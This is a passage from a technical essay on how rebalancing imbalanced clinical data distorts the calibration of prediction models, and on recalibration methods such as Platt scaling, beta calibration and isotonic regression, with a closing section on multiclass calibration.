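For logistic regression, the formula is never off by more than 0.1, whichever method the developers used. It also gives the correct sign when the event is the more common class. In a dataset of patients with sepsis, the event was survival, and 92.6% of patients survived. Balancing the data makes survival look rarer than it is, so the formula predicts an intercept of +2.53. The three rebalanced models had intercepts of 2.53 and 2.54, and they greatly underestimated patients' chances of survival.

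Across all ten datasets, rebalancing raised the Brier score by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. In the diabetes data used for the last row of the table, the XGBoost model (a form of gradient boosting) had a Brier score of 0.027 when trained on the original data and 0.162 after oversampling. Its AUC was 0.83 in both cases.

The formula gives the shift that rebalancing causes in a well-calibrated model's predictions, but some models are poorly calibrated even without rebalancing. Andersen and colleagues also tested a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care, using 3.7 million measurements, of which 1.85% were low. Without rebalancing, it had a calibration intercept of −2.73 and a slope of 0.11, so its predictions were far too high on average and far too extreme. Leaving the data alone avoids the shift caused by rebalancing but does not guarantee calibration.

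### Why copies and invented patients shift tree models less

Undersampling shifts every kind of model in the table by about the predicted amount, but oversampling and SMOTE do not. The gradient-boosting model for deaths in intensive care shifted by 3.16 after undersampling but only 0.91 after oversampling. Andersen and colleagues do not explain this gap, but it may come from how tree models work.

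A logistic regression has one weight for each feature and one intercept, so it cannot treat the copies of a patient differently from similar patients. When half the rows come from ill patients, it has to raise the predicted risk for everybody. A decision tree can put the copies in an end node of their own. Suppose a tree requires at least 20 rows in each end node. In the original clinic data, a node around one ill patient must also include at least 19 others, most of them healthy. After oversampling, the ill patient's own 49 rows are enough to fill a node. The tree can then predict a risk of 100% in that node and 0% for the healthy patients around it. Few new patients fall into that node, so most get a low predicted risk, as if the data had never been balanced.

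In a random forest with fully grown trees, each end node contains patients of only one class, so its share of ill patients is 0% or 100% however many times each patient appears and whatever the class weights are. Oversampling can still change how often an ill patient is included in a tree's training data. Each tree uses a random resample that includes any given row with a probability of about 63%. A patient with 49 copies appears in practically every resample, which might raise the predicted risk near that patient by a factor of about 1.6, far less than 49.

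Undersampling affects even a fully grown tree. It removes healthy patients whose features are similar to those of ill patients, so the tree predicts illness over a larger region of the feature space.

The smaller shift does not mean that the model is well calibrated, because trees that isolate copied cases give predictions that are too extreme. In the intensive-care mortality model, oversampling lowered the calibration slope from 0.87 to 0.66. On the undiagnosed diabetes data, AutoGluon, which combines several kinds of model, had an intercept of −2.04 after SMOTE, much closer to zero than −3.18. But its slope fell from 0.98 to 0.17 and its AUC from 0.84 to 0.73.

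SMOTE also changes the likelihood ratios, which the derivation of the formula assumes to be constant. A point on the line between two patients is, on average, closer to the middle of the class than either of them. If the two were picked at random and independently, the variance of the invented patients would be two-thirds of the real variance. Picking close neighbours reduces this shrinkage when there are few features, but with hundreds of features even the nearest neighbour is far away. Intharah and colleagues summarise theoretical work which finds that the invented cases do not generally follow the distribution of the real rare class, and that their density vanishes at its edges. In data with very many features, SMOTE preserves the average of each class but reduces the variation and makes the cases correlated. The arithmetic that reverses the shift from undersampling therefore does not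 repair a model trained with SMOTE.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, concludes from experiments with tree models that SMOTE's effect on calibration is "real but small". The study tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, with ten repetitions each, and measured the average ECE.

| Training method | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
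| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |

One would expect this pattern if trees isolate the copies. Liu's forests had no depth limit and could split any node with two or more patients. The class imbalance was also mild in most of the datasets. In four of the five, the frequent class was at most 3.2 times as large as the rare one, so even the full shift would multiply the odds by at most 3.2.

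The fifth dataset had 34 rare cases among 2,417, a rate of 1.4%. SMOTE raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.019. This is small on the usual scale, but it means the predictions were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which is more than the event rate.

Undersampling raised the ECE on that dataset to 0.395, which Liu attributes to the training set shrinking to about 50 cases. Liu's evidence is a second forest trained on a random sample of the same size, which had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced 1:1, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of class proportions. A model that learned only the class proportions from balanced data would give every case a probability of 50%, and its ECE would be 0.486. The odds shift alone could therefore account for most of the increase in ECE.

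### Does rebalancing improve the ranking?

A developer might accept distorted probabilities in exchange for a better ranking, since the probabilities can be adjusted later. So it matters whether rebalancing ever raises the AUC.

The best evidence for oversampling comes from a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues describe in detail. Kovács programmed 85 oversampling methods and ran them on 104 imbalanced datasets with four kinds of model. Unlike most such comparisons, this one was not run by someone testing their own method. On average, oversampling with SMOTE did better than leaving the data alone for every kind of model and every score. It raised the AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. The choice among the 85 methods mattered much less, as the best of them beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009.

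Decision trees have an obvious reason to benefit from balancing because, as Elkan observed, pruning can leave them with a single node. Kovács's other models were nearest neighbours and small neural networks. The benchmark included no strong ensemble of trees and no comparison with class weights or a tuned cut-off. Intharah and colleagues cite a later preprint by Elor and Averbuch-Elor, which found that balancing helps weak models but not strong ones.

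Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with medical models in mind in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 situations, with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, 8 or 16 features, and training sets of half, exactly or twice the recommended size. For each situation, they generated 2,000 datasets and trained 30 models, using six algorithms with each of four rebalancing methods and without rebalancing. The table shows the median AUC at an event rate of 2% with 8 features and the recommended 1,797 patients, of whom about 36 had the event.

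| Training data | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Oversampled | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| SMOTE | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine and helped the random forest. It also gave both models better calibration slopes, and adjusting the intercept afterwards could then make their overall calibration slightly better. This is the clearest case for rebalancing in a clinical setting. However, no rebalanced model scored above 0.84, which an ordinary logistic regression achieved on the original data. The simulated features followed bell curves, which suits logistic regression, so the result might differ for data with more complicated patterns. Carriero and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned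 the support vector machine and XGBoost less thoroughly than the random forest, and better tuning might have closed some of the gap without rebalancing.

Rebalancing worsened the predicted probabilities in almost every case. At an event rate of 20%, the uncorrected versions of the four algorithms in the table were well calibrated, and nearly all the rebalanced versions overestimated risk. The one exception was the random forest with oversampling, which stayed well calibrated, possibly because its trees isolate the copied cases. The other two algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, have undersampling built in. Even on data that had not been rebalanced, their median intercepts were −1.27 and −1.30, close to the −1.39 that the formula predicts.

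The exception did not hold in real patients. Carriero and colleagues repeated the comparison on 34,098 people in intensive care in Boston, 17% of whom died within 90 days of admission. They trained on 976 patients and tested on the other 33,122. Every rebalanced model overestimated the risk of death, including the oversampled forest. Rebalancing worsened the ranking of patients by risk for every algorithm except the support vector machine, and a random forest trained on the original data ranked them best.

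Rebalancing brought little or no gain in AUC in other clinical studies. In the ten datasets of Andersen and colleagues, the AUC changed by a median of −0.002 after oversampling, −0.004 after undersampling and −0.01 after SMOTE. The only notable improvement was in the random forest for low blood sugar, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Intharah and colleagues report on 1,566 models developed in four large health databases and then tested on data from outside the database of origin. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks.

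Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) defend resampling for some clinical uses in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted unplanned readmissions among 7,570 urology patients, 10% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. A random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on the original data and 0.96 with ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE. The predicted risks after resampling were too high, but Welvaars and colleagues argue that such a model could still be useful where doctors only need to tell low-risk from high-risk patients.

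An AUC of 0.96 for readmissions is suspiciously high. The researchers kept a separate test set in its original proportions, but they calculated the scores for each resampled dataset by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the rows and testing on the remaining fifth. If an invented patient is in one part and the real patients it came from are in the other, the model is in effect tested on data it was trained on. The undersampled data contain no invented patients, and the forest's AUC on them was 0.83, practically the same as without rebalancing. Undersampling did raise the AUC of neural networks from 0.74 to 0.78 and that of support vector machines from 0.68 to 0.74, but these were two of the three weakest models to begin with.

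### What 25 years of SMOTE studies measured

SMOTE's reputation depends a good deal on the scores that researchers choose. Intharah and colleagues examined this in November 2026, in an audit of 76 papers from the literature on the method, 71 of them empirical studies. The most common score in those studies is the G-mean:

G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

In the clinic example, the correct model flags nobody at a 50% cut-off, so its sensitivity and G-mean are both 0. At the same cut-off, the model trained on balanced data flags 1,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 77.5%, a specificity of 91.4% and a G-mean of 0.84. It therefore scores higher, although it ranks the patients no better than the correct model does and its probabilities are much worse. Lowering the correct model's cut-off to 2% would raise its G-mean to 0.84 as well.

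Intharah and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by training six kinds of model on 106 datasets, with and without SMOTE, which gave 636 comparisons.

| Score | Share of comparisons in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

SMOTE appears to improve the two scores that depend on a cut-off. It raises AUC about as often as it lowers it, with a median gain of zero. The Brier score was worse with SMOTE in 470 of the 636 comparisons (74%). When Intharah and colleagues tuned the cut-off of random forests and gradient boosting on the training data without resampling, the G-mean was higher than with SMOTE by a median of about 0.04.

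Few of the 71 studies could have shown this. Only three compared their method with moving the cut-off, and only one compared it with plain class weights. The share of studies comparing their method with no resampling fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. None of the 71 used a calibration measure to evaluate a method.

In their audit, Intharah and colleagues also estimate, from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. If the clinic's developer oversampled all 10,000 patients to 19,600 rows and then set aside 30% of the rows at random, nearly every ill patient in the test set would also have copies in the training set, which a flexible model could recognise. Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, studied the over-optimistic results that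 can arise from combining resampling with cross-validation. Intharah and colleagues cite a review of more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

Resampling before the train-test split also hides the damage to calibration. In the clinic's oversampled test set, half of the rows would come from ill patients. Among rows with a predicted risk of 84.5%, about 84.5% would come from ill patients, and the calibration curve would follow the diagonal. A developer who checked calibration would find nothing wrong, and doctors would then assign an 84.5% risk to patients whose real risk is 10%.

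## Correcting probabilities after training

A developer who has already trained a model on balanced data does not have to retrain it. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and converts each of its probabilities into a new one. In the clinic, a successful conversion would turn the 84.5% that the rebalanced model gives 800 patients into their real risk of 10%. Some methods calculate the conversion from the class proportions alone. Others learn it from the outcomes of additional patients, by fitting anything from a single number to a curve with many steps.

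### Reversing the rebalancing by formula

Balancing the clinic's data multiplied everyone's odds of disease by 49, so dividing by 49 undoes it. A predicted probability of 84.5% means odds of 5.44, and 5.44/49 is 0.111, or 1 to 9, which is a risk of 10%. The other two groups return from 19.8% to 0.5% and from 96.7% to 37.5%. For any change in the class proportions, the rule is

corrected odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [t / (1 − t)]

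where π is the natural prevalence and t is the share of ill patients in the training data. Elkan proved an equivalent theorem. For undersampling, developers often use the version that Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, derived from Bayes' rule:

p = βq / (βq − q + 1)

Here q is the model's probability and β is the share of healthy patients that the developer kept. The clinic kept 200 of 9,800, so β is 0.0204. With q = 0.845, the numerator is 0.0172 and the denominator is 0.172, which again gives 10%.

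The formula requires no data from additional patients. It is exact if rebalancing changed only the class proportions, not the features of patients within each class, and if the model learned the balanced data perfectly. Elkan stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities, regardless of how a classifier estimates them. The formula therefore carries over errors in the model's probabilities, and it enlarges them when those probabilities are near 100%. If the rebalanced model gave the top group 99% instead of 96.7%, the formula would return 67% instead of 37.5%.

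Piccininni and colleagues call their version a plug-in estimator, because the developer plugs the rebalanced model's output into the equation. They tested it with logistic regression and tree-based models, on simulated data and the International Stroke Trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated and ranked patients equally well. They conclude that resampling is hard to justify when the aim is calibrated predictions, since the developer of a clinical model would have to correct the probabilities that resampling distorted and would end up with the same ranking as from the original data.

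Undersampling still makes sense when the data are too large to process. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, build the correction into the training itself. They keep every rare case and choose which frequent cases to keep according to how informative each one is. If a healthy patient with features x has a probability π(x) of staying in the data, the model fits

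log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the population − ln π(x)

and the software uses only the population part for new patients. Suppose the clinic kept 2% of the healthy patients in the lowest group, 20% in the middle group and all of them in the top group. The sample would then have 45 ill and about 179 healthy patients from the lowest group, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.02 gives the correct odds of 0.005. Wang and colleagues prove that this estimator is at least as precise as any other in a large class, and they used it on more than 0.3 trillion records of whether people clicked on links.

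### Where the formula goes wrong

SMOTE breaks the formula's first condition because the patients it generates do not have the same features as real ones. Liu applied the formula to gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE and found that it did not help. The average ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesises that the changed features are the cause.

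The way tree models respond to extra cases is another explanation. Andersen and colleagues' gradient-boosting model for deaths in intensive care had a calibration intercept of −0.36 after SMOTE, although the class proportions implied −3.03. Its predicted odds were only about 1.4 times too high, so dividing them by 21, as the formula requires, would leave them 14 times too low.

Random forests cause subtler problems. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta, Canada. Each record covered a 10 by 10 kilometre area on one day, and only 0.06% of the training records had a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the records without fires, trained forests of 500 fully grown trees and corrected the predictions with the formula. The predicted number of fires should have been about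 the same for every forest, but the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest. The total rose with the share of fire-free records they kept and with the number of features considered at each split, which developers tune.

In simulations, the number of features a forest considered affected its corrected probabilities much more than its uncorrected ones. Trees that can choose among more features resemble each other more, so their average moves closer to 0% or 100%. Before correction, the highest prediction was 95.2% for a forest that considered two features and 98.4% for one that considered all ten. The formula converted these to 37.3% and 64.9%. The two forests' average predictions were virtually the same before correction, but afterwards the ten-feature forest's average was 4.9% higher.

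The share of frequent-class records kept for training matters because single trees overestimate the rare class when the data are unbalanced. The researchers grew trees on datasets of a million simulated cases and compared the average prediction on new cases with the true average. The two matched when 49.8% of the cases were positive, but the trees predicted 19% too many events at a prevalence of 6.1% and 23% too many at 2.1%. In the clinic, an error of that size would mean predicting 247 cases instead of 200. Keeping more of the frequent class makes the training data less balanced and so increases the overestimate, which the formula cannot remove.

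This contradicts the common belief that trees neglect rare classes, but Phelps and colleagues do not claim that trees always favour them. When the simulated features followed bell curves, the excess was less than 4%. In the wildfire data, using different software or a smaller set of features could reverse the effect of the sampling rate. The effect of the number of features at each split appeared in every version they tried.

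The formula also needs a different factor for a balanced random forest, which draws a new balanced sample for each tree from the full data. In the clinic, each tree would draw 200 times from the ill patients and 200 times from the healthy ones, with replacement. Each ill patient would have a 63% chance of being in a tree's sample, and each healthy one a 2.0% chance. By Phelps and colleagues' reasoning, the odds then rise by a factor of about 31, not 49, so correcting with 49 would turn a true risk of 10% into 6.6%. This reasoning counts each patient once, however often they are drawn, which is reasonable for fully grown trees because copies do not change what a node predicts.

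### Refitting the intercept

A developer who doesn't trust the formula's factor can estimate it from patients' outcomes. The method is the regression that defines the calibration intercept, now used as a correction:

corrected log-odds = a + log-odds of the model's probability

The software uses the model's probabilities and the outcomes of a group of patients to find the value of a that makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of events. For the clinic's rebalanced model, a would be −3.89, the same shift that the formula gives. For a gradient-boosting model that SMOTE had barely shifted, the correction would be much smaller.

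Refitting the intercept corrects only a model's average predicted probability. Carriero and colleagues did this for all 30 kinds of model in their simulations. Every calibration intercept became 0, which was guaranteed because they fitted and tested the correction on the same patients. The Brier scores also became similar, but the calibration slopes did not change. At an event rate of 2%, XGBoost had a median slope of 0.52 after undersampling and 0.25 after oversampling, so its predictions were still far too extreme.

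This can be serious in clinical use. Suppose a model has a calibration slope of 0.5 and its intercept is refitted so that it predicts exactly 200 cases. The model then predicts risks of 0.02%, 7.4% and 69.8% for the three groups, whose actual risks are 0.5%, 10% and 37.5%. A doctor relying on these predictions would tell the 200 patients at highest risk that they probably have the disease, when most of them do not.

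Even after this correction, rebalanced models were rarely better calibrated than models trained on the original data. Carriero and colleagues found exceptions only among support vector machines trained on undersampled data and random forests trained on undersampled or oversampled data. They ask researchers to consider whether it is ethical to discard much of the patients' data for such slight gains.

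### Why a fitted correction needs other patients

Correction methods use the gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, which can be much smaller on a model's training data than on new patients. For example, a decision tree that gives every training patient a separate end node predicts 100% for each ill patient and 0% for each healthy one. Its calibration on those patients is perfect, leaving nothing to correct. Among new patients to whom the tree gives 100%, perhaps a third are ill.

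Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, recommend using one part of the training data to train the classifier and the other to fit the correction. They give the classifier the larger part because it has many more numbers to estimate. They made an exception for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, and used all the training data for both steps.

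The patients used to fit the correction must also have the natural class proportions. If the clinic's developer balanced them too, about 84.5% of those given a predicted probability of 84.5% would be ill, so the correction would leave the inflated probabilities unchanged.

Splitting the data is a problem when a disease is rare, because there are few events to divide between training and correction. If the clinic's developer reserves 30% of the patients for the correction, that leaves 140 events for training the model instead of 200, and 60 for the correction.

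### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects the spread of the predictions as well as their average. John Platt introduced it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number and are not probabilities. The software fits a logistic regression with the score s as its only feature:

corrected log-odds = a + b × s

Many developers now use Platt scaling for models that already produce probabilities, with the probability itself as s. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this cannot correct a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. For such a model, the correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the predicted log-odds, so they cannot also be a straight-line function of the predicted probability. Using the log-odds of the model's probability as s solves this problem. The table shows both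 versions for the clinic, assuming that all 10,000 patients are available to fit the correction.

| | 9,000 patients | 800 patients | 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced model | 19.8% | 84.5% | 96.7% |
| Platt scaling on the probability | 0.4% | 13.9% | 24.2% |
| Platt scaling on the log-odds | 0.5% | 10% | 37.5% |
| Observed share with the disease | 0.5% | 10% | 37.5% |

The top two groups are close together on the probability scale, at 84.5% and 96.7%, but the second has nearly four times the risk of the first. A straight line cannot rise steeply enough between them, so it overstates the lower risk and understates the higher one. This error is easy to miss because the corrected probabilities are far better than the rebalanced model's own. Phelps and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations, where the error affected few cases, but mostly those at the highest risk.

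The version that uses the log-odds is the same regression that defines the calibration slope, so it achieves weak calibration on the patients used to fit it. It cannot correct an error in only one part of the range, such as the 18% that the faulty software shows for the clinic's top 200 patients.

Platt scaling on the probability does work for one kind of model, which pulls its predictions towards 50% in a particular S-shape and so rarely gives anything close to 0% or 100%. For these models, the correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the predicted probability, and Phelps and colleagues prove that this remains true after undersampling. Random forests and boosted trees often pull predictions towards 50%, though not in exactly this shape.

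To compare the methods, the researchers simulated data with known true risks and gave the undersampled models different faults. They fitted the corrections to 100,000 cases, about 2,080 of them events. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared difference between corrected and true risk) at a prevalence of 2.1%.

| Correction | Model is perfect on balanced data | Model pulls predictions towards 50% | Model pushes predictions towards 0% and 100% | Model makes random errors |
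|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0 | 1.30 points | 5.69 points | 0.54 points |
| Platt on the probability | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt on the log-odds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Platt on the log-odds, with a smooth curve | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The formula works perfectly when the model is perfect, but it is by far the worst method for a model with a systematic distortion, where its error of 5.69 points is more than twice the average risk. The fourth method replaces the straight line with a smooth curve, using a generalised additive model. It is never far from the best, and Phelps and colleagues recommend it in general, including in the version published in 2025. They advise using Platt scaling on the probability only if it would have suited the model trained without undersampling.

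They also found that a fixed choice of correction can mislead a developer who is comparing models. With Platt scaling on the probability, the perfect model has an error of 0.31 points and the model that pulls predictions towards 50% has an error of 0.02 points, so the developer would choose the distorted model. The Brier score would hardly reveal the mistake, since it was 0.02025 for the perfect model and 0.02024 for the distorted one.

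A test on real data agreed with the simulations. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise a type of forest cover found in 7% of 38,500 records, keeping only a tenth of the records of other types. Platt scaling on the log-odds had the best Brier score, 0.0227, followed by the formula at 0.0228 and isotonic regression at 0.0232. Platt scaling on the probability had the worst, 0.0245.

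### Beta calibration

Beta calibration adds a third number, so that the correction can stretch low and high probabilities by different amounts:

corrected log-odds = c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to 0, so a has far more effect than b. The reverse is true when p is near 100%. If a and b are equal, the equation is Platt scaling on the log-odds. If both are 1 and c is 0, the probabilities do not change, so the method can leave a calibrated model as it is, which Platt scaling on the probability can't do.

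Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced the method in 2017 in *Beta Calibration*. They explain that the logistic curve suits scores that follow a bell curve within each class, but many classifiers, including naive Bayes, produce heavily skewed scores. The beta distribution can describe skewed values between 0 and 1. If the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds in the equation above.

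The third number lets the equation correct the clinic's faulty software, which gives the top 200 patients 18% and everyone else the right risk. With a = 0.54, b = 14.7 and c = −2.50, the equation returns the correct risks for the three groups, 0.5%, 10% and 37.5%. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because three numbers can usually match three groups exactly. The equation is also dangerous for predictions outside the data. A new patient to whom the software gives 25% would get a corrected risk of 73%, although no patient in the data had a prediction near 25%.

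Phelps and colleagues suggest beta calibration for random forests trained on undersampled data, because it can learn both the distortion the forest introduces into the probabilities and the effect of undersampling. They have not tested this suggestion.

### Isotonic regression

Zadrozny and Elkan described a correction that uses no equation. It sorts the patients by score, divides them into ten equal groups and replaces each score with the share of patients in its group who had the event. In the clinic, the top tenth would contain the 800 patients at 10% and the 200 at 37.5%, and all of them would get 15.5%. More groups would separate them, but each group's share would then depend more on chance.

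Isotonic regression uses the data to choose the groups, by the same pooling of neighbours used to draw a calibration curve. The corrected probabilities form a step function that never decreases as the original prediction rises. The method assumes only that patients with higher predictions do not have lower risks. Its errors in the table are therefore identical for the first three models, whose distortions kept the patients in almost the same order.

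The lowest and highest steps of an isotonic regression fit can depend on very few patients. Suppose the six patients with the highest predictions, in ascending order, turn out to be healthy, healthy, ill, healthy, ill and ill. The algorithm pools the third and fourth to a rate of 50% and leaves the last two at 100%. Every new patient with a prediction in that top range then gets a risk of 100%. If the last patient had been healthy, the top four would all have got 50%, so a single outcome can halve the predicted risk.

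The top step of an isotonic regression fit is 100% whenever the patient with the highest prediction is ill. If the patients at the top of a clinic's ranking have a true risk of 37.5%, this happens in 37.5% of samples. More data do not prevent it, but they narrow the range of predictions that the top step covers.

At the other end, the algorithm gives 0% to everyone ranked below the first ill patient. If the risk in the lowest group is 0.5%, about 200 patients on average would get a predicted risk of exactly zero. Phelps and colleagues had to replace predictions of 0 and 1 with 0.00001 and 0.99999 because the logarithmic score was otherwise undefined.

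### How many events a correction needs

Corrected risks become less precise as the correction fits more numbers. The table gives the range in which 95% of corrected risks would fall for the clinic's 200 highest-risk patients, whose true risk is 37.5%. These ranges are a best case because the calculation assumes that the model's predictions have the right shape for all three methods and that isotonic regression finds the three groups.

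| Events used for the correction | Patients | Intercept only | Platt scaling on the log-odds | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 27% to 49% | 22% to 55% | 16% to 59% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 33% to 43% | 30% to 45% | 28% to 47% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 34% to 41% | 32% to 43% | 31% to 44% |

With 20 events, refitting only the intercept is the most reliable correction if the slope is right, but the result is still rough. With so few events, a more flexible method may replace a systematic error with a random one.

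The methods differ more when predictions vary continuously. Phelps and colleagues also ran their simulation with a prevalence of 0.22%, fitting the corrections to 100,000 or 1,000,000 cases. These are the typical errors for the model that is perfect on balanced data.

| Correction | About 220 events | About 2,200 events |
|---|---|---|
| Platt on the log-odds | 0.018 points | 0.006 points |
| Platt on the probability | 0.045 | 0.039 |
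| Platt on the log-odds, with a smooth curve | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.082 | 0.041 |

An error of 0.082 points is more than a third of the average risk. With ten times as many events, the error of isotonic regression halved and the smooth curve did as well as the straight line. Platt scaling on the probability barely improved, because its error came from the wrong shape rather than from chance.

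A correction can score well on average even when it is fitted to very few events. On the dataset with 34 rare cases, Liu found that isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the models trained with SMOTE from 0.019 to 0.006, although each correction was fitted to only about 8 rare cases. Because the prevalence was 1.4%, a correction that assigned everyone a risk of about 1.4% would also have a very low ECE, so this result does not show that isotonic regression estimated the highest risks well.

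### What no correction can restore

The formula, the refitted intercept, Platt scaling and beta calibration all preserve the ranking of patients by risk, and therefore the AUC, provided that the fitted slopes are positive. Isotonic regression can change the AUC slightly because it gives patients on the same step equal risks.

Recalibration therefore cannot restore information that the model lost in training. Suppose rebalancing had left the clinic with a model that gives the same score to the 800 patients at 10% and the 200 at 37.5%. Any correction has to give all 1,000 the same new probability, at best their average risk of 15.5%. That number would be calibrated, but a doctor who refers patients at a risk of 25% or more would refer none of them. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, XGBoost had a median AUC of 0.82 on the original data and 0.76 after oversampling, and no correction of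 its probabilities could have closed that gap.

Liu's results show that the AUC can still fall after a correction. Recalibrating the SMOTE models cut the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and to 0.025 with isotonic regression. But the AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848 after Platt scaling, which erased the whole gain from SMOTE, since the models trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.850. Liu calls the loss in ranking negligible because the recalibrated models are compared with those trained on the original data. Part of the loss comes from reserving 30% of the training data. The rest may come from pooling the predictions of five models, each with its own correction, which can change the order of patients from different groups.

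Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the study does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. The models trained on the original data had an ECE of 0.052, and recalibration would probably have improved them too.

The table compares the corrections for a model with two classes. The numbers of events are rough guides, drawn from the clinic's ranges and from Phelps and colleagues' simulations. If prevalence in the setting where doctors use the model differs from prevalence in the original data, the formula needs the new prevalence and the fitted methods need data from patients in the new setting.

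| Correction | Assumption | Events needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Rebalancing changed only the class proportions, and the model learned the balanced data well | None | Wrong for SMOTE and unreliable for random forests |
| Refitted intercept | Everyone's log-odds are off by the same amount | About 100 | Leaves predictions too extreme or too flat |
| Platt scaling on the probability | The model pulls predictions towards 50% in an S-shape | 100 to 200 | Understates the highest risks of a model that fits its balanced data well |
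| Platt scaling on the log-odds | The correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the predicted ones | 100 to 200 | Cannot repair an error in one part of the range |
| Beta calibration | The scores of each class roughly follow beta distributions | More than Platt scaling | Can go badly wrong for predictions outside the data |
| Isotonic regression | Higher predictions never mean lower risk | Thousands | Unstable at the highest risks, and gives risks of exactly 0% or 100% |

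## Classifiers that choose among many diagnoses

Many diagnostic programs choose from a list of conditions, usually a few common ones and many rare ones. HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, has seven categories. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports 7,470 images after excluding repeated pictures of the same lesion. Of these, 5,403 show moles and only 73 show dermatofibromas, a harmless kind of skin nodule.

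A neural network for such a task computes a score z for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The network's probabilities for the conditions on its list always add up to 1, even when the patient has a condition that is not on the list.

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so the software gives each finding its own yes-or-no probability, and the earlier sections apply to each finding separately. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 30 findings and 142,928 training images. The winning team had an average AUC of 0.926 and an average F1 of 0.352 at a fixed cut-off of 50%. The third-placed team ranked images less well, with an AUC of 0.883, but had the best F1, 0.450. The paper discusses this under the heading of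 calibration, but F1 at a 50% cut-off can't show which team had the better probabilities, because a model with exactly the right ones may never reach 50% for a rare finding.

### Three meanings of calibration

With two classes, one probability determines the other. With more than two, calibration can mean at least three things.

The first concerns only the top prediction, the class with the highest probability. Among cases where that probability is p, the top prediction should be right a fraction p of the time:

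P(top prediction is correct | its probability = p) = p

The second, class-wise calibration, applies the same test to each class k, whether or not it is the top prediction:

P(class is k | p_k = p) = p

The third, full-vector calibration, requires that among patients who received the same complete list of probabilities (q_1, …, q_K), the share with each condition k is q_k.

The first test can reveal little, as the clinic example shows. Suppose 160 of the clinic's 200 ill patients have a mild form of the disease and 40 have a severe form. A new model must classify each patient as healthy, mild or severe.

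| Patients | Healthy, predicted and actual | Mild, predicted | Mild, actual | Severe, predicted | Severe, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 99.5% | 0.49% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 800 | 90% | 9.8% | 8% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 200 | 62.5% | 36.75% | 30% | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| Cases among all 10,000 | 9,800 | 196 | 160 | 4 | 40 |

The model's top prediction is "healthy" for everyone, and the probability it gives matches the observed frequency in every group, so its top predictions are perfectly calibrated. Yet its probabilities for the severe form add up to only 4 expected cases, when there are 40. Checking calibration separately for each class reveals this error, but averaging over patients makes it look small. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, is only 0.36 percentage points for the severe form because so few patients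 have it.

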